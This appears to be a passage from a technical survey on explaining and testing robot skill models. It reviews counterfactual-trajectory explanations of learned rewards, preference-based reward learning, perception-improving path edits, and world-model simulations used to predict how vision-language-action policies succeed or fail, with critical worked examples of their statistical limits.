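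*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) presents a method that shows the operator a short stretch of a recorded run next to an alternative that starts in the same state. Each is labelled with the average reward per step that the learned function gives it. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight scores 4, and one that swerves towards the other lane scores 2. The operator can guess that the function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

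The method changes actions, as *ACTER* does, so every alternative is a path that the robot could really have taken. An algorithm searches for the pair with the best weighted sum of six criteria, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Criterion | What the search favours | How it measures this |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A clear difference in reward | The gap between the two averages |
| Proximity | An alternative close to the original | The distance between each step and the most similar step of the other path |
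| Diversity | A pair unlike those already shown | Differences in length and starting time, and whether the alternative scores higher or lower than the original |
| State importance | A start at a decisive moment | How strongly the policy favours some actions over others |
| Realisticness | A path that a robot trained on this reward might take | The alternative's average reward minus the original's |
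| Sparsity | A short pair | The total number of steps |

"Validity" here means only that the output changed. The formula printed for state importance appears to have the wrong sign. It gives the entropy of the policy's action distribution, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. If the code follows the formula, the search tends to start from states where no action is much more likely than the others.

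The search resembles *RACCER*'s, but it looks for a good explanation instead of a particular action:

1. It takes one state of the recorded run as the starting point.
2. It picks a partly explored sequence of actions, favouring those that have led to good pairs so far.
3. It adds an untried action and continues at random, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step.
4. It scores the resulting pair and updates its estimates for the actions that led there.
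5. After ten such trials, it commits to the action with the best estimate and repeats the process from the next state, until the alternative ends.
6. It does all this for every state in the recorded run and keeps the best pair.

The search ignores actions that the policy would almost never take. It takes about 15 seconds per explanation and needs a simulator that can return to earlier states. A simpler algorithm takes about 5 seconds. It departs from the original trajectory for three steps and then lets the robot's policy continue.

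### A rescue that scores too little

Suppose a robot in a burning building stands on a cell with a fire extinguisher, and a person is trapped three cells away. The operator wants a rescue to count for 10 points and each step that ends at the extinguisher to count for 1, but the robot has learned that a rescue is worth only 2. It can rescue someone from a neighbouring cell, so it walks two cells, rescues the person and walks back.

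| Path | Learned reward at each step | Learned average | Average the operator intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: rescue the person and return | 0, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Alternative A: stay at the extinguisher | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alternative B: walk to the person, wait one step and return | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Alternative A shows that the learned reward function scores leaving the person in the fire higher than rescuing them. The robot may still rescue the person if its policy has only learned to imitate the demonstrations, but further training on this reward would probably make it stay where it is.

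Alternative B would reassure the operator, because it shows that the robot loses reward if it fails to rescue the person. Both alternatives differ from the original by 0.4, so they do equally well on the first criterion, but B is much closer to the original, while A does better on realisticness. The weights that worked best in Wehner and colleagues' experiments were 0.98 for proximity and 0.30 for realisticness, so the search could easily choose B. An operator looking for faults would do better to ask for alternatives that score higher than what the robot did.

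Multiplying every reward by 10 would not change the best behaviour, so the operator can't treat a gap of 0.4 as large or small in itself. It is safer for her to look at which of two equally long paths scores higher, but this can mislead her if the paths are too short. The pairs from this search averaged 2.8 steps. If the pair in the example ended after two steps, the robot would have scored nothing for walking towards the person and could have scored 1 per step by staying. Staying would score higher even with the correct reward, so she might reject a sound model.

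### A neural network in the operator's place

Wehner and colleagues tested the method in a simulated burning building with seven people to rescue. The intended reward was 10 points per rescue and 1 per step at the extinguisher. They trained a policy on this reward, recorded 1,000 of its runs as demonstrations, and used another algorithm to infer a reward function from them. No person gave demonstrations or saw the explanations.

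A neural network stood in for the human. It studied 800 pairs, described by 46 features such as the number of people rescued and the distance to the extinguisher. It then predicted the reward of each path in new pairs, and the difference between the two. Wehner, in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, the master's thesis behind the paper, gives the correlations between these predictions and the learned reward. The 600 test pairs came in equal parts from the three ways of generating them:

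| How the algorithm made the training pairs | Difference between the two rewards | Reward of each path |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo search | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Three departures, then the robot's policy | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| At random | 0.15 | 0.31 |

On new pairs from the same generator as its training pairs, the network reached about 0.95 with all three methods. The much lower figures in the table show that it had mostly learned to judge the kind of pair it was trained on. A correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues add that the learned function was noisy and often gave different rewards to similar situations, which would make it hard for anyone to predict.

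Researchers can use a model in place of an operator to show that the pairs contain usable information about the reward, and to compare algorithms without recruiting people for each version. But the results depend on which model they use. When Wehner and colleagues replaced the network with a linear model, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and the simpler algorithm produced better training pairs than the Monte Carlo search. Nobody knows whether the network or the linear model learns more like an operator.

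An operator would also not study 800 pairs, which would take more than two hours at ten seconds each. Short pairs did little to help the network, which can process 46 features at once, but Wehner and colleagues warn that people may need them. Every training set consisted of pairs, so the experiment can't show whether a pair is more informative than two unrelated paths with their rewards.

The largest gap is that the network only had to predict the learned reward. In the example above, it could score perfectly by learning that a rescue earns 2 points, without being given the intended value of 10. An operator has to compare the learned reward with what she wants, and only an accept-or-reject test with people could measure how well operators do this.

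### Imagined preferences that teach the robot

In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the participants taught the robot. The robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which one they prefer. As in Lee and colleagues' lessons about mud, the reward is a weighted sum of features, but here the robot has to learn the weights from the person's answers.

The robot keeps a range of weights that fit the person's answers so far. To prepare a question, it samples some very different sets of weights from this range and computes the best trajectory for each, as if those weights were the person's true preferences. It then picks the two trajectories whose comparison should be most informative. An outer search also alters the scene, for example by moving objects on a table or changing the surface of a road, until the two trajectories differ in a way that helps reveal the person's preferences.

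Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person dislikes asphalt or grass, and it shows one route over each. If the route she dislikes is worth one point less to her, the system expects her to choose the other with probability

e^1 / (e^1 + e^0) = 73%

When she chooses the grass route, the probability the robot assigns to her disliking asphalt rises from 50% to 73%. A second such choice would raise it to 88%. The formula allows for people who sometimes choose carelessly.

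In the user study, 25 people each answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The experimenters told them what to prefer, so that the true reward was known. A robot arm with a cup of coffee should avoid passing over electronics, and a delivery robot should avoid asphalt. One of the other methods showed random trajectories in random scenes. The third relied on the robot's current best guess, with some random variation. The table gives medians:

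| Measure | *CRED* | Random trajectories | Current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Reported workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The gains in accuracy were significant except when compared with random trajectories on the table task. Tung and colleagues mention a few outliers there who may not have followed the instructions.

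The study also shows why simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. In an earlier test with ten simulated users, random trajectories in random scenes were competitive with *CRED* on the delivery task. Real participants found those trajectories harder to compare, and the robot learned less from their answers. A simulated user can process any trajectory without difficulty, as could the network in Wehner and colleagues' experiment.

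Six questions are few enough for an operator to answer, and *CRED* gives her a better chance of ending up with a sound model, but she can't tell from it whether the model is sound. Participants never saw the learned reward or decided whether to accept it, and the experimenters could calculate the correlation only because they had chosen the true reward themselves.

A high correlation can also hide a serious omission. In the delivery task, the true weights were −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass, −1 for length and −0.1 for each of two other surfaces. If the features vary independently and by similar amounts, a robot that learned a weight of zero for grass and the correct weights for everything else would still score 0.93, but it might drive across its owner's lawn.

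### A path that looks more competent

The third kind of alternative is meant for the people around the robot. Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues studied a robot that guides a person through a simulated warehouse in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026). They used 2,964 eight-second recordings in which 60 people followed the robot in virtual reality and then rated its competence from 1 to 5.

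The researchers used these recordings to build a causal model that predicts whether the follower will give a high rating (4 or 5). They drew the causal links by hand and estimated the probabilities from the data. In the model, perceived competence depends on the robot's initial angle to the goal, how much it turns in total, how its direction changes, and how its distance to the goal changes. The model sorts each of these into 4 to 11 typical patterns.

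If the model predicts a low rating, a search tries changing one factor to a neighbouring pattern, then tries combinations of two changes, and so on. It stops at the first combination for which the model predicts a more than 90% chance of a high rating. The data contain, on average, fewer than two recordings for each of the 1,760 possible combinations, so the search considers only those that occur more than five times.

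Diehl and colleagues tested the altered paths online in two phases, with 40 different people in each. Participants watched ten original and ten altered scenes from above and rated how competent they thought the robot seemed to the person following it:

| Scenes in which the model | Original path | Altered path |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted a low rating | 1.96 | 3.59 |
| Wrongly predicted a low rating | 2.69 | 3.42 |

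Both increases were significant. The average rose by 1.6 points in one phase and 0.7 in the other. Diehl and colleagues describe these as increases of 83% and 27%, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. If the same five answers were numbered from 0 to 4, the first increase would be 170%.

In the second phase, online participants gave an average rating of 2.69 to behaviour that the original followers had rated 4 or 5. Diehl and colleagues infer that the model can find further cases where an average user would want a correction. The difference could equally mean that people who watch a robot from above judge it differently from people who walk behind it.

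The model leaves out walls and pedestrians, and in one of the 20 scenes the altered path headed towards a wall. The researchers could not know how the follower would have reacted to the new path, so they left her movements unchanged. As a result, the robot pulls away from the person it is supposed to guide in some videos.

These limits matter because a robot can look more competent while performing worse. The model tends to favour direct motion towards the goal over turning away from it. If a robot turns away to let a pedestrian pass, a straighter path would look more competent but be less safe. If it turns because it has lost track of its position, a smoother path would remove the sign that could have warned the operator.

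Appearance sometimes matters. A museum guide robot that confuses visitors is failing at part of its task, and visitors' ratings would be evidence of how well it does that part. The ratings would have to come from people who followed the real robot on its new path, and they still would not show that the path was free of obstacles.

### What a generated alternative is for

An alternative trajectory can serve three purposes, which call for different measurements:

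| Purpose | Example | What should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Help a person evaluate the model | Wehner and colleagues | Her decisions to accept or reject |
| Help the robot learn what she wants | *CRED* | The learned reward |
| Make the robot look better | Diehl and colleagues | Observers' ratings |

Only alternative trajectories that expose the learned reward give the operator evidence about whether the skill model is valid. To do so, they must show the model as it is, including behaviour she would not want. A system that helps the robot learn changes the model, so what she knew about the old version may no longer hold. A system that makes the robot look better can raise her opinion of it even though its reward is still as faulty as before.

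In Wehner's plan, a person studies the explanations, finds where the reward differs from their values and gives new demonstrations to correct it. The person would then need to inspect the new reward, since the correction may have failed or caused another fault.

A policy may fail to earn the reward it was trained on, even if that reward is correct, for instance because the gripper is too weak to hold the cup. The operator therefore has to see what the policy does as well as check the reward.

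*CRED*'s question format could be used to test the learned reward. After training, the operator would see new pairs of trajectories from scenes she expects the robot to encounter, and pick the better one in each pair before learning which the reward scores higher. Every clear disagreement would be a reason to doubt the model. If she agreed with the reward on all of 20 randomly drawn pairs, the true rate of agreement would be above 83%, according to the interval used earlier for successful runs. Pairs chosen to reveal faults could expose one sooner, but they couldn't be used for that estimate.

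## Simulated what-if runs of large neural robot policies

An operator who taught an arm with CC-LfD can tighten a constraint and see where the gripper would go. Many newer robots instead run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in everyday language into motor commands. One VLA can carry out a wide range of tasks, but whatever it has learned about keeping a cup upright is somewhere in its weights, so the operator has no keyframe to select or constraint to edit.

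The operator can still change the scene, the instruction or the training data. The instruction is the easiest to change, but "keep the cup upright" works only if the network has learned to follow such instructions, because nothing discards a motion that tilts the cup. To change the training data, someone has to collect demonstrations and retrain the network. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) points out that specialists can also steer a VLA by altering its internal activity. Few operators could do that.

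Most what-if questions about a VLA therefore concern the scene. Researchers answer them without rearranging a real table by using a world model, which here means a network that predicts future video from the current images and the robot's actions. It can start from an edited photograph instead of a hand-built simulation.

### One what-if run, step by step

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, describe a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. Their world model is a version of the video generator Veo 2. They trained it further on robot recordings so that its videos follow a given sequence of robot poses. In one of their examples, a robot with two arms has to put a banana in a bowl, and the what-if question is whether it could do the same with a pink brush:

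1. An image editor adds the brush to the picture from the overhead camera, following a written description.
2. Someone changes the instruction from "put banana in bowl with handover" to "put pink brush in bowl with handover".
3. The policy also needs pictures from the side and from both wrists, so another version of Veo generates these from the edited picture.
4. The policy receives the four pictures and the instruction, and outputs about one second of motion.
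5. The world model receives the same pictures and the planned robot poses, and generates the next frames for all four cameras.
6. The policy responds to the generated frames, and steps 4 and 5 repeat until the video is eight seconds long.
7. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

The early image counterfactuals from Edinburgh also began with an edited picture, but they predicted a path or a result directly from it. In a simulated run, the policy reacts to the generated consequences of its own movements. If the gripper nudges the brush aside in the video, the policy has to reach for it in its new place.

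The loop also lets errors build up. Suppose a world model has a 97% chance of getting each second right and never recovers from a mistake. About 78% of its eight-second videos would be right throughout, but only 16% of its one-minute videos would be. Clearing a table takes more than a minute, and Choromanski and colleagues list consistent videos of a minute or more as a milestone still to reach.

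Some impressive results come from replaying recorded actions in a world model. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies. Its world model received the first image and the sequence of actions for each of 90 sessions per policy, so the policies never had to respond to a generated frame. This method can't be used for a scene that nobody has built, because no actions have been recorded there.

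### How well simulated success tracked real success

Choromanski and colleagues first tested familiar scenes, running eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos, and others were in another language or were more or less specific than usual. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

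They then made four kinds of change to the scenes and compared five versions of the policy. They also looked separately at the version that had done best in familiar scenes:

| Change | What the researchers added | Predicted effect on the best version | Comparison of the five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small distractor | A soft toy of 8–10 cm | Among the smallest | Tracked real success closely |
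| Large distractor | A soft toy of 25–30 cm | Among the smallest | Tracked real success closely |
| Background | A red, green or blue cloth | Larger | Tracked real success closely |
| Object | An unfamiliar object to handle, such as a teacup | Largest | Harder to judge, because every version did badly |

To check the predictions, the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables as closely as they could and ran the policies there. Including those on the familiar scenes, they ran more than 1,600 real trials. None of the earlier what-if systems was checked physically on anything like this scale.

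For the best version, the correlation between predicted and real success across the types of change was 0.86. The ranking error was 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate it, the researchers find the largest difference in real success rate between each type of change and any other that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then average these differences across all types. If there were four types and the simulator swapped two whose real success rates differed by 12 percentage points, the error would be (0.12 + 0.12 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.06.

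If the correlation of 0.86 comes from one success rate for each of the four changes, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to almost 1. Adding the unchanged scene as a fifth point would narrow the interval, but it would still include zero. The close match in the separate comparisons of five policies makes it less likely that the result is due to chance.

Neither measure shows whether the predicted success rates are accurate. If the real rates for three changes were 80%, 60% and 40% and the simulator predicted 40%, 30% and 20%, the correlation would be perfect and the ranking error zero. A developer could still use those predictions to choose between versions of a policy, but an operator who requires at least 75% success would reject the policy for the first change, even though its real rate is 80%.

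According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulation. All eight policies in the DeepMind test were versions of the same model.

### Looking for danger in generated scenes

The videos can also show why a policy fails. When the best version had to handle an unfamiliar object, it often went for a familiar one instead. For example, when it was told to put the pink brush in the bowl, it reached for the banana. An operator who sees this learns that the problem is how the robot follows the instruction, and has no reason to blame its grip.

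Choromanski and colleagues used the same method to search for unsafe behaviour. They generated pairs of scenes and requests, and a second AI model kept only those where the hazard depended on both the picture and the words. In one scene, a person's hand is near a red block and the instruction is "Quick, grab the red block!" The robot reaches for the block and touches the hand. In another scene, the robot closes a laptop without removing a pair of scissors that could break the screen. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour.

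Most of the earlier image methods didn't search for failures like this, and the simulator finds them without putting anyone's hand at risk. But the researchers give examples instead of a rate, so we can't tell how many of the predicted dangers were false alarms or how many real dangers the simulator missed. A predicted collision could give an operator good reason to run a careful real test, but she couldn't take a set of videos without collisions as proof of safety.

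### Contacts that never happened

The video is most likely to be wrong when the gripper touches something. In one of the DeepMind videos, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes scenes that usually stay stable until contact, after which the object may fall apart or change into an unrealistic shape.

In a simulated video, an error that looks normal is more dangerous than an obvious one, such as a dissolving mug, which would probably make an operator distrust the video. *ProWorld* (2026) gives the example of a gripper that misses an object, followed by frames in which the object rises with the gripper anyway, so the video shows a success that the robot's actions could not have produced.

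Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, use the term optimism bias for world models' tendency to predict success even when the robot's actions should fail. They trace it to the training data. Robot recordings mostly show successful demonstrations, because researchers collect few failures and often filter them out. A world model can therefore learn that a gripper near a mug usually leads to a lifted mug, and give too little weight to what the gripper does. To test for this bias, Yang and colleagues keep the scene the same but change the actions so that the task should fail, for example by making the gripper hold the object too weakly, let go too early or overshoot. They report that the bias is pervasive among the 12 model configurations they tested.

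Training a world model on failures can reduce errors in its predicted success rates. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares a world model that received extra counterfactual training with a baseline, using 240 action sequences from four policies. The average error in success rate was 12.92 percentage points for the baseline and 7.08 for the new model. A line fitted to the baseline's predictions would give a success rate of about 9% for a policy that always fails, because the baseline predicted that some failed grasps would complete the task. The reference success rates came from a conventional simulator, so the new model's error could be larger on a real robot.

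A person or a program also has to judge the video. The DeepMind researchers used people but plan to use automated judges, which can also be wrong. *RoboWorld* includes cases where an automated judge gave top or nearly top scores to videos in which the scene had hardly changed. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) tries to prevent a related mistake with written rules. Its judge must not count a success if the object moves while the gripper is merely near it, or reaches its goal only after the gripper has let go. An operator would need to check for the same problems, ideally with the video slowed down around each contact.

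Simulated runs can underestimate or overestimate a policy's success. The DeepMind simulator made the policies look worse than they were, and so did *ViTacWorld* (2026), a world model that also predicts touch. In 600 pairs of real and generated runs, *ViTacWorld* underestimated success by 9 points on average, and by 26 points for one version of a cucumber-peeling policy. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they were, although that comparison had only five real runs for each task and policy. An operator therefore can't correct for the error by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

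Even a world model that is pessimistic on average can lead someone to approve a run that will fail. Suppose a policy would succeed in 60 of 100 scenes. The world model wrongly shows failure in 15 of these 60 and success in 5 of the other 40. Its predicted success rate is 50%, below the true 60%, but the policy would fail in 5 of the 50 scenes where the model shows success. Comparing average success rates would not reveal this. *ViTacWorld* similarly states that its results support comparisons between policies but don't establish that generated and real runs agree trial by trial.

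### Missing the point where a policy starts to fail

An operator who has seen a few good runs most needs to know how much the scene can change before the robot fails. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models can locate that point. Starting from scenes in which a policy succeeded, they gradually moved, turned or resized one object. They kept pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They collected 60 pairs in each of two conventional simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, and measured the success rates again with fresh runs. Each world model then had to predict the success rate for both conditions in every pair.

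In one RoboTwin task, turning a bottle by a further 20° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Of seven world models that simulated the same two scenes, four predicted that the policy would do better after the turn and one predicted no change. The other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points, so an operator who relied on any of the seven would have missed that the skill had stopped working.

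Across the RoboTwin pairs, the best of the seven world models for each type of change predicted the right direction 69% of the time for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Repeating the runs in the original simulator gave the right direction at least 95% of the time, so random variation between runs explains little of the world models' error.

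The world models also made the policies look less sensitive to changes than they were. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the predicted change in success was smaller than the reference change. This is partly due to how the researchers chose the pairs, because no prediction can overshoot a drop from 100% to 0%. But even the best world model for each type of change was off by 46 to 50 percentage points on average.

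In LIBERO, the world models correctly predicted whether the policy's success would rise or fall at most 18% of the time. That is worse than a coin flip because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. For instance, when a book's angle changed from 40° to 50°, the policy's success fell from 100% to 70%, but three world models predicted 0% at both angles. An operator relying on those predictions would conclude that the robot can't handle the book at all and wrongly reject the policy for the 40° angle.

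Zhang and colleagues also compared where the runs failed. One policy had to arrange blocks by size. In the reference runs, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing a block in 16%. In the videos generated by one world model, these figures were 6% and 46%. Someone who used those videos to improve the robot would collect demonstrations of placing, even though the robot failed more often at grasping.

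Even the world model that best matched the policies' success rates, with an average correlation of 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stages at which the policies failed.

These results are much worse than DeepMind's, but the tests differed. Veo was not among the seven world models. The DeepMind test averaged over many scenes and compared broad types of change, while Zhang and colleagues looked for cases where a small change has a large effect. They also compared the world models mostly with a conventional simulator. Two tasks used a real humanoid robot, a Unitree G1, but without changing the scene. So world models may be useful for deciding which broad type of change deserves a real test, but may still fail to show how far the bottle can turn.

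### Ranking policies and informing a person

No published study seems to have measured what operators conclude from generated what-if videos. In existing research, people watch such videos only to judge individual clips. The DeepMind scorers marked whether the robot had completed the task. For *RoboTrustBench* (2026), three people rated each of 1,260 generated videos against up to 13 criteria. The researchers wanted to know whether the videos were trustworthy and did not ask anyone to decide whether to let a robot run.

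A tool for ranking policies and an explanation for an operator can use the same videos but need different tests. The ranking tool works if its order matches the real order over many runs, even if it underestimates every success rate and nobody watches the videos. The explanation works only if it helps the operator make better decisions about the robot. She may see three videos instead of 80, and she usually has one policy to approve or reject. Knowing that this policy is the best of eight doesn't help her if all eight drop the cup.

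Studies of other kinds of information give some idea of how people might respond to simulated runs. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. For each of 16 household tasks, participants saw some combination of success rates and descriptions of failures, then a video of a real robot attempting the task. Some of this information came from a similar task, and some was presented as the robot's own estimate for the task in the video.

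Each type of information made participants feel better able to assess the robot, and success rates had a larger effect than descriptions of failures. Participants reported more trust and confidence when the success rate was higher. They wanted real results from similar tasks as well as estimates for a new task, which a what-if simulator could supply.

But the "estimates" in this study were real results labelled as estimates, so they were accurate. The study therefore can't show whether people would notice a bad estimate. If people base their trust on the number on the screen, a world model that overestimates success could lead them to trust a robot that is about to fail.

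### Reading recorded runs as a graph

The closest evidence on people's decisions about neural robot policies comes from Bauer and colleagues, who worked with recordings of real runs. They wanted to help people see how a policy fails and decide which demonstrations to collect next. Their program divides each run into short stretches and groups those that the policy's network represents in similar ways. Each group becomes a node in a graph, captioned as a person might describe that part of the task. Arrows show how often one behaviour followed another and how often the runs ended in success or failure. Users can click on a node to watch the runs that passed through it.

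Eighteen participants analysed 60 runs of a robot arm for each of three tasks: setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking. They used the graph for one of the first two tasks and an ordinary video browser for the other, and could use either for the third. They then picked the type of demonstration they thought would improve the policy most.

The researchers scored each of these options by collecting 30 extra demonstrations for it, retraining the policy and measuring its success. This answers a what-if question about training data by actually changing the data. In the table-setting task, the original demonstrations had never included the milk carton in its leftmost position, and only new demonstrations with the carton there improved the policy. An operator could not test several options this way during an ordinary working day.

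| Measure | Graph | Videos | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure, out of 100 | 38.7 | 64.8 | −26.1 (−38.4 to −14.0) |
| Effort, out of 100 | 38.1 | 61.0 | −22.9 (−37.7 to −7.8) |
| Confidence, out of 100 | 61.3 | 58.8 | +2.5 (−9.8 to +15.5) |
| Success lost by not choosing the best option, in points | 7.9 | 7.0 | +0.9 (−6.1 to +8.5) |

The graph made the work feel less rushed and less demanding, and 16 of the 18 participants chose it for the third task. It did not measurably change their decisions or their confidence. But with so few people, the data are consistent with the graph making the chosen policies anywhere from 8.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. The cooking task also gave participants little chance to show good judgement, because none of the options made a significant difference.

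Participants chose how to improve a policy, so they never had to approve or reject one. They also saw only what the robot had done, not what it would do in a changed scene.

One could build the same kind of graph from generated runs to give an operator a quick overview of hundreds of what-if videos. But its arrows would be only as reliable as the world model. In the block task, the graph could show most failures at the placing stage when the real problem was the grasp. The operator would also have less reason to watch the individual videos, where she might notice the mistake.
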